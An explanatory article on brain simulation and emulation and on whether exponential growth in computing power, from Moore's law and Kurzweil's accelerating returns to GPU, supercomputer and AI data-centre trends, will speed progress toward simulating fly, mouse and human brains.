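# Exponential growth in computing power and the pace of progress in brain simulation

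## What do "brain simulation" and "exponential growth in computing" mean?

Brain simulation means running a computer model of the activity of all or part of a brain. Neuroscientists use these models to test ideas about how nervous systems work. Some model a handful of cells, while others are crude versions of an entire human brain. Larger or more detailed models take more computation, so forecasters have long tied the future of brain simulation to the growth of computing power, which has doubled every year or two over much of the computer age. They reason that if a brain performs a finite amount of computation, steady doubling must eventually produce a machine that can match it, and progress along the way should keep getting faster. This argument depends on the terms "brain simulation" and "exponential growth in computing", each of which people use to mean quite different things.

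### Neurons, spikes and time steps

Neurons are the cells that carry electrical signals in a brain. Each one gathers input through branching fibres, the dendrites, and the input pushes the voltage across its outer membrane up or down. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs along an output fibre, the axon. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in their textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, call the axon the neuron's "output device". It ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to another. A strong synapse moves the receiving neuron's voltage a lot, a weak one hardly at all. These strengths change with experience, and neuroscientists think that learning and memory rest on the changes. (Not every neuron spikes. In the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, most seem to signal through smooth changes of voltage.)

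A program that simulates a network of neurons stores a few numbers for each neuron, such as its present voltage, and a strength, a delay and the identity of the receiving neuron for each synapse. It then repeats a three-step cycle, described in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021). First, it sends the latest spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Next, it delivers each spike to its target, placing it in a buffer so that it takes effect after the right delay. Finally, it advances every neuron's state by a small time step and records which neurons have crossed the threshold, which produces the spikes to send in the next cycle.

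Two of the network models in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so simulating one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. A third model has no synaptic delay below 1.5 milliseconds, so no spike can arrive sooner and the processors need to exchange spikes only once every 15 steps. A simulation runs in real time if it completes one second of brain activity in one second, and ten times slower than the brain if it needs ten seconds. Size alone therefore describes a simulation poorly, because a modest machine with enough memory can simulate a very large network slowly.

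### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of biological detail. By these definitions, every emulation is also a simulation, so "brain simulation" covers both.

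Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not recover the missing memories, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

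The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, and they also put it in symbols. Let x be the state of the brain, I its input and O its output, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

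Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" strictly. It must have a complete and verified connectome, which is a synapse-by-synapse map of the connections between neurons. It must also have neurons with internal structure, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate. A network of simple threshold units does not meet them, however many units it has. Other researchers use the phrase "whole brain" loosely, but Zanichelli and colleagues require a model to include at least 90% of the neurons of the brain it represents, which is about 77 billion for a human.

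### Levels of detail

Brain simulations can differ widely in their level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. The three coarsest represent mental functions, brain regions or the average activity of neuron populations, and do not include individual spikes. Each level from the fourth down adds detail to the one above.

| Level | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing state of synapses |
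| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | How proteins assemble, and where in the cell they sit |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

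Most large simulations work at level 4 with point neurons. A point neuron has no internal shape: it adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The commonest version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit and needs one equation,

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I,

where u is the voltage, u_rest the voltage at rest, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When u reaches the threshold the program records a spike and resets u. The equation leaves out the machinery that makes a real spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley supplied that in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, with separate terms for the sodium and potassium currents that flow as channels in the membrane open and close.

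A compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion currents. This lets it represent a local spike in one branch of a dendrite while the rest of the cell stays quiet, which a point neuron model cannot do. Some compartment models have thousands of segments, though two to five may be enough for many purposes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Molecular dynamics, near the bottom of the table, tracks individual atoms. Its simulations cover a few microseconds at most, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way. They expect the method to help indirectly, by supplying measurements for coarser models.

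Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's programme assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level above the atomic, finer details stop affecting what happens on the larger scale. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict how a beam grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain does too, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. If a cut-off does exist, any forecast depends heavily on where it lies, because the computing required rises steeply with each more detailed level.

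### What goes into an emulation, and how many neurons it has

According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an emulation needs recordings of neural activity, a connectome and a computer model. The model consists of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how fast a neuron recovers after firing. Even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these parameters. To set them, researchers record neurons in living animals, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that detect light from cells engineered to glow. To map the connectome, they cut dead tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices and reassemble the images in software. More computing power can run the equations faster, but researchers still have to collect the recordings and tissue in a laboratory.

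Four animals serve as the usual milestones, and the steps between them are large.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | – |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 470 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 |

### Moore's law and the measures people confuse with it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described an earlier version in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He counted components of every kind and tracked the number per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, until manufacturing defects spoil too many chips and the cost per component rises again. In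 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) slowed his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to larger chips (a factor of about 20), finer lines (about 32), and cleverer design that wasted less of the chip's surface (the remaining 100). He thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

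Transistor count, chip speed and price-performance are different measures. Chip speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second, which engineers usually state in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Moore addressed speed separately in 1965, remarking that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. By 1975, the component count had grown about 65,000-fold, while the cost per function had fallen only "several thousand-fold" by Moore's account.

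Another measure of computing power is the speed of the largest supercomputer, which headlines about brain simulation tend to use. The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge set of linear equations. The Chinese machine LineShine entered at the top in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That was about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine still led in November, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) also reports its speed on High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, a test that depends far more on fetching data from memory. That speed was 22 petaflop/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. Delivering spikes requires many scattered memory lookups, so a Linpack score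 probably overstates a machine's useful speed in a brain simulation.

### The doubling formula

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N0 and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

A doubling time of two years means growth of about 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade.

Forecasters mostly use the formula backwards. Suppose a simulation needs F times as much computing as anyone has today. Setting N(t) equal to F × N0 and solving for t gives

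waiting time = T × log2(F),

where log2(F) is the number of doublings that make up the factor F. For a thousandfold shortfall log2(F) is just under 10, and at a two-year doubling time the wait is about 20 years.

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing needs changes it fairly little. Underestimating the shortfall by a factor of ten leaves out 3.3 doublings, which take less than seven years if the doubling time, T, is two years. An error in T changes the wait proportionally. If T is three years instead of two, the wait for a thousandfold gain rises from 20 years to 30, and the wait for a millionfold gain rises from 40 to 60.

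If the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, differences in neuron count between animals can be converted into years of growth in computing power. Going from a fly-sized to a mouse-sized simulation at the same level of detail takes nine doublings, or 18 years at a two-year doubling time. Going from mouse to human takes a little over ten, or about 20 years. If a more detailed simulation needs a hundred times more computation per neuron, that adds 13 years.

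All of this requires that T stay constant and that F and N refer to the same thing. If the shortfall is in FLOP/s, the doubling time of transistor counts is the wrong number to put in. Budgets complicate the choice further, because the speed of the largest machine depends on how much computation a dollar buys and also on how many dollars somebody spends. When both grow exponentially, their rates add:

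1/T = 1/T_price + 1/T_budget,

where T_price is the doubling time of price-performance and T_budget that of spending. If each doubles every two years, the speed of the largest machine doubles every year, and a thousandfold shortfall closes in 10 years instead of 20. A laboratory whose budget stays flat still waits the full 20.

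## Why would faster computers make brain simulation progress faster each decade?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2004) recalled how he first came to think of the brain in terms of computing power. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a mainframe computer see in stereo, and the machine was far too slow for that, let alone for the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, but Moravec thought it needed faster computers. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated the gap in power between computers and nervous systems at a factor of one million.

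If computing power keeps doubling, such a gap eventually closes. Moravec refined the argument over the next two decades, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote their own versions. All three mainly wanted to forecast machine intelligence, and used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of Moravec's next book, describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". Kurzweil's version bears most directly on brain simulation because he expected engineers to scan and copy brains in detail, whereas Moravec did not expect them to build intelligent machines by copying brains neuron by neuron.

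### Linear and exponential extrapolation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes most bad long-range forecasts to the "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace. He says people assume this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He prefers the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself grows exponentially.

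*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) uses the human genome as one example. According to the book, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years, and sceptics who allowed for better methods still expected it to take a century or so. But if output doubles every year, the yearly totals, in ten-thousandths of the genome, are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After seven years their sum is only 127, or little more than 1% of the genome, but it passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year. The real project was scheduled to take fifteen years and finished slightly early.

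Kurzweil saw the same pattern in electronic and software replicas of neurons, which he said had grown from single cells to clusters of tens, then hundreds, then thousands. However, the genome was an unusually convenient target because biologists knew roughly how many letters it had and only had to read them.

### The five premises

Applied to brain simulation, the argument needs five premises:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
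2. A brain performs a finite amount of computation, which researchers can estimate.
3. More computing power yields better simulations.
4. The other inputs, such as brain maps and recordings, keep pace.
5. These trends continue for as long as the job takes.

If computing power grows exponentially and simulating a brain takes a finite amount of it, we can predict when a computer will be powerful enough. Predicting when a brain will be simulated also requires the premises about better simulations and other inputs. The premise that the trends continue matters more when the predicted date is further away.

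### Computing grows: the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the growth of computing with a general thesis, the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each advance helps to make the next. His mathematical model has two parts. The power of computers, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, W, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available:

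V = C1 × W and dW/dt = C2 × V.

Together these give dV/dt = k × V, where k = C1 × C2, so V grows exponentially with a doubling time of about 0.69/k.

Kurzweil then argues that as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which speeds up the accumulation of knowledge. If spending also grows exponentially, k is no longer constant and the growth rate rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

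The model assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. If discoveries get harder, so that doubling computing power less than doubles the rate of discovery, the same equations give growth as a power of time, such as t² or t³, which is much slower in the long run than exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, Kurzweil argues that his assumption is conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better type of transistor and a better processor design each raise speed by their own factor. This argument addresses how much each discovery is worth, but not whether discoveries become harder to make.

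As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off as a new one takes over.

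More recent figures support part of this. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that computing now doubled about every sixteen months. But in 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year, which would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold over 18 years. By his figures, computing kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time stopped shrinking.

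Without exponential growth in computing, simulations could still get bigger, but only through larger budgets or more efficient software.

### A finite brain: two ways to estimate it

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from a piece of nervous system that engineers can partly imitate, the retina at the back of the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

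1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The estimate depends heavily on that last multiplication, in which Moravec scaled up by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give a factor of 1,000 and an estimate a hundred times lower. As a check, he used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess-playing power was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured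 that fraction, so the match adds little support for the estimate.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compares Moravec's figure with a direct count of the brain's signals. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounds the result to 10^17 operations per second. Kurzweil does a similar calculation with fewer connections and gets a figure between Moravec's and Bostrom's.

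These methods measure different things. Moravec allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he admits is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He is estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to reproduce the combined work of a group of a thousand neurons without representing the neurons themselves. Such a program might match the brain's outputs but would not be an emulation. Bostrom represents every neuron, but as a simple standardised unit. Both assume that finer biological detail can be left out. If it can't, a brain may still perform a finite amount of computation, but neither figure measures it, and the argument no longer gives a date.

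### Does more computing give better simulations?

Moravec's main evidence that hardware drives progress comes from the history of AI. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. The field made little progress in that time. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and software began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Chess programmers had kept access to big machines throughout because computer companies liked the publicity. Their programs improved steadily for forty years, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could examine.

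This comparison between a field with fast machines and one without is useful, but chess also attracted talented programmers, and it rewards brute-force search more than most tasks do. Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed another difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Few people would expect that to work, which suggests that the supply of researchers also limits progress.

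A later case more clearly shows hardware holding back a good idea for decades. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early one-layer neural network, told Kurzweil that stacking many layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. According to Kurzweil, networks with many layers began to excel only in the mid-2010s, once computing and training examples had become cheap enough. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about 2.8-billion-fold.

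Researchers in chess and neural networks could easily check whether a bigger machine did better by playing games or counting errors. But a brain simulation has to resemble a brain, and a faster computer does not correct a wrong model. Speed helps most when modellers already know what to simulate but lack the computing power to run it, or when they need to test many versions of a model against good recordings. Otherwise, it gives them larger simulations that are no more accurate.

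### Do the other inputs keep pace?

None of the three authors thought hardware was enough. Kurzweil calls it "necessary but not sufficient", and expects brain scanning to supply much of the rest. He treats scanning as an information technology that follows the law of accelerating returns, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that its resolution and bandwidth double every year. If he is right, sufficiently detailed brain maps should be available at about the same time as computers powerful enough to use them.

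Bostrom instead argues that less neuroscience is needed, because the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out fairly uniform and organises itself through experience. In one experiment, researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and that region became sensitive to visual features. If a few learning rules can organise the cortex, neuroscientists need to discover only those rules and a rough starting layout. Bostrom estimated that this would take fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess".

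This shortcut does little to help anyone who wants an emulation. It might produce a machine that learns like a child, but it would not reproduce the connections of an existing adult brain, which someone would still have to map.

Suppose a simulation needs computing and brain maps in equal measure, computing doubles every two years, and mapping capacity doubles every four. After 20 years, computing has grown about 1,000-fold and mapping 32-fold, so the largest simulation based on a real map has also grown 32-fold. The extra computing power can't make accurate simulations any larger without more maps. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the field's need for more and better experimental data. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen raised a related objection against Kurzweil, that the brain becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it.

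### Will the trends continue?

Moravec was reassured by the failure of earlier predictions that chips would stop improving. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chip features three micrometres wide were close to the limit, because the light used to print them had a similar wavelength. Each component also relied on deliberately added impurity atoms, which had become so few that random variation in their number would soon put most components out of specification. Manufacturers solved these problems, and chips improved faster than before. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec expected the same outcome.

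Bostrom was more careful, and thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Growth might well continue after that, but the past trend would no longer be a good reason to expect it. Forecasters would have to turn to physical limits, which show how much growth is possible but not when it will happen. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 180-fold in fifteen years, which is less than the 500-fold difference in neuron count between a fly and a mouse. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom added that he had meant to outline only the case for early superintelligence, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033.

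### Why a thousandfold error costs only 20 years

The argument's main strength is that even a large error in estimating the computing power needed to simulate a brain changes the predicted date relatively little. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold underestimate delays the date by only 20 years. Under linear growth, where machines gain the same amount of power each year, a similar mistake could turn a ten-year wait into one of 10,000 years.

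Bostrom's low and high estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain differ by a factor of 1,000. Assuming that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, he predicted that supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. He noted that if simulations needed finer time steps, a tenfold increase in the computing required would add only three to five years. If the brain needed a million times more computing than Moravec thought, the hardware would arrive 40 years later at a two-year doubling time, a long delay but still within many people's lifetimes.

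This tolerance applies only to errors in estimating how much computing a simulation needs, and only while computing power keeps doubling. Faster computers can't make up for a missing connectome, the map of connections between neurons.

In 2005 Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power, but that AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. The date when hardware reaches that level is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to when AI will advance. This doesn't refute Moravec, who had predicted that nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person. He was waiting for the same power at about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

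### Faster by which measure?

If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in one decade, about 1,000-fold in two, 33,000-fold in three and a millionfold in four. Suppose that a laboratory can simulate 1,000 neurons today and that the computation needed is proportional to the number of neurons. It can then simulate 32,000 neurons after ten years and about a billion after forty. Measured in neurons, progress therefore accelerates, from 31,000 added in the first decade to roughly a billion in the fourth.

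Progress also accelerates when measured as a percentage of a human brain. The simulation covers 0.1% of a brain twenty years before it reaches full scale and 3% ten years before, so the last decade adds the remaining 97%.

Researchers also measure progress by species. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* uses a scale of five organisms: the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Without the zebrafish, whose larva has nearly as many neurons as a fly, each step takes about two decades of steady doubling.

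Synapse counts may be a better guide to computing needs, since a simulation has to deliver spikes to each synapse. *Research Report* (2025), the web edition of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives about 6,200 synapses for the worm, 50 million for the fly and 500 million per cubic millimetre for the mouse, whose brain is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. With Moravec's figure of 100 trillion for humans and a two-year doubling time, the steps compare as follows.

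| Step | Increase in neurons | Years | Increase in synapses | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm to fruit fly | 470-fold | 18 | 8,000-fold | 26 |
| Fruit fly to mouse | 500-fold | 18 | 4,400-fold | 24 |
| Mouse to human | 1,200-fold | 20 | 450-fold | 18 |

The steps from one species' brain to the next come at an almost even pace when brain size is measured in neurons. They get somewhat shorter when it is measured in synapses, but only because the animals happen to differ by smaller factors further up the scale. Simulations would reach a new species about every 20 years, while the number of simulated neurons grew exponentially.

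Steps of equal size come faster each time only if the doubling time shrinks, as it would under Kurzweil's double exponential. As the doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one, a thousandfold step would take 30 years, then 20, then 10. At the steady doubling time of sixteen months that Kurzweil gave in 2024, each step in neuron count takes 12 to 14 years, and the steps don't get faster from one animal to the next.

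## Is computing power still growing exponentially?

Computing power is still growing exponentially by most measures, but the doubling times differ so much that a forecaster has to choose one carefully.

| What doubles | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre (Nvidia's top chips) | 2016–2022 | 3 years |
| Speed of a single processor | 1986–2003 | 20 months |
| Speed of a single processor | 2015–2018 | 20 years |
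| Computation per dollar (AI chips on the market) | early 2010s–2026 | 2.5 years |
| Computation per dollar (AI chips that companies bought) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2018 | 14 months |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2018–2026 | 2 years |
| Largest AI data centre | 2024–2026 | 7 months |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 9 months |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (Nvidia's top chips) | 2007–2025 | 13 years |

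Computing power grows a thousandfold in about six years at the pace of the largest AI data centres, and in about 20 years at the pace of the fastest supercomputer. Memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a dollar's worth of hardware can fetch stored data, takes about 130 years to grow that much. Brain simulations depend heavily on memory, so the slower-growing measures in the table matter a good deal to them.

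### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor made it faster as well as smaller. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4, V² halves, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so its power use halves. Twice as many transistors now fit on the same area. The new chip has double the transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat than the old one.

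This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended when voltages stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. By the mid-2000s, they could not lower that voltage much further. With V fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds at a few gigahertz. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, runs at 1.55 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop computer from 2002.

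Transistors kept shrinking, though more slowly than Moore's two-year doubling. According to Nvidia's specifications, its P100 chip of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density rose 3.9-fold in six years. Since designers could not run the extra transistors faster, they used them to build more processors (cores) that work side by side. LineShine has 13.8 million cores. The speed of a single processor has almost levelled off. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts its growth at 52% a year between 1986 and 2003 but only 3.5% a year after 2015.

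Parallel hardware suits brain simulation in that neurons also work in parallel, so a program can divide them among its cores. But it must compute the time steps one after another. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation running in real time must finish each step, including the exchange of spikes across the machine, within 0.1 milliseconds, or 155,000 cycles at LineShine's clock speed. More cores allow a bigger network, but past a certain point they hardly shorten each step, so they are little help in simulating a year of learning in less than a year.

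### Better chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Among each year's fastest models, the speed of arithmetic on 16-bit numbers grew by 68.7% a year, nearly the pace of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Launch prices rose by 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

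*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, similarly estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Some of that gain came from rounding numbers to fewer bits. Such numbers need less circuitry, so halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers found that their models still work with very coarse numbers, and have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little or no room to go further.

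A brain simulation benefits only if it can use the same kind of arithmetic. Scientific programs often rely on 64-bit numbers, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of about two years among the top models. 64-bit speed has fallen since 2022 because Nvidia now gives that part of the chip a low priority. The units Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply small matrices in a single step also speed up AI models much more than they speed up a network of sparse, irregular connections.

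More recent figures look better. Epoch AI also calculated the performance per dollar that buyers got in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, excluding gains that come only from using fewer bits per number. It rose 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with a range of 1.4 to 2.3). But it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. One jump in a three-year series is weak evidence of a trend.

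### Bigger budgets

The performance of the largest AI supercomputers has grown much faster than that of the chips inside them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study, found that the leading machines had doubled in performance every nine months. The number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 per year. The better chips also cost more, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance per chip.

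Growth then sped up. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Measured in equivalent H100 chips, it rose from about 100,000 in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026.

Total AI computing power has followed a similar course. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. The computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

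If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much capacity each year as the year before, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. A laboratory with a fixed budget benefits only from the growth in capacity per dollar, so it would need 17 years for a thousandfold gain, compared with seven and a half for the AI industry as a whole at its present rate. If the longer-run doubling time of 2.5 years is the better guide, the laboratory would need 25 years.

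### Slower growth in supercomputing

Scientists who simulate brains have mostly used publicly funded supercomputers, and the boom has not extended to these machines. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list, in 1993, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s. By June 2018, according to a TOP500 review that year, the fastest ran at 122 petaflop/s, two million times as fast. LineShine, which still held the record in November 2026 at 2.198 exaflop/s, is only 18 times as fast as the 2018 machine. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines has also slowed, from doubling every 15 months to doubling every two years.

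The slowdown is worse at the bottom of the TOP500 list, where ordinary university machines sit. According to Space Daily, the speed of the 500th machine grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that. The 500th machine's speed rose from 0.716 petaflop/s in June 2018 to 2.66 petaflop/s in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is about 18% a year, or a doubling about every four years.

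One cause is the end of Dennard scaling. Chips' efficiency stopped keeping up with their performance, so faster machines needed more electricity, and computing centres ran into the limits of their buildings. They then had to build a larger facility or wait for better chips, as TOP500 explained in an earlier analysis, and many kept their old machines longer. Another cause is competition from AI data centres for new hardware. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to this competition.

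The gap between data centres and supercomputers is already wide. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so a data centre equal to 1.1 million of them has a peak of about 10^21. LineShine reached 7.9 × 10^18 on a benchmark that allows low-precision arithmetic. Comparing a theoretical peak with a measured speed exaggerates the gap, but doesn't account for a roughly hundredfold difference. If neuroscientists could rent a large share of such a data centre, their biggest simulations could jump ahead of the supercomputing trend. But that jump would come from a larger budget and would not recur every decade.

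### Memory and the links between chips

Arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory for decades. In the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory bandwidth among the top models doubled every 2.7 years, half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed. Memory size grew at almost the same rate as bandwidth. After allowing for rising prices, the bandwidth that a dollar buys grew by 5.6% a year.

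Shrinking transistors lets designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip, but most of the data is still stored on separate memory chips and has to reach the processor through a limited number of connections, which don't get faster as transistors shrink. Memory cells are also hard to shrink, since each stores a bit as a small electric charge that becomes harder to read as the cell gets smaller. From 2016, Nvidia used high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted close to the processor. This sharply raised both bandwidth and capacity, but memory still lagged behind arithmetic.

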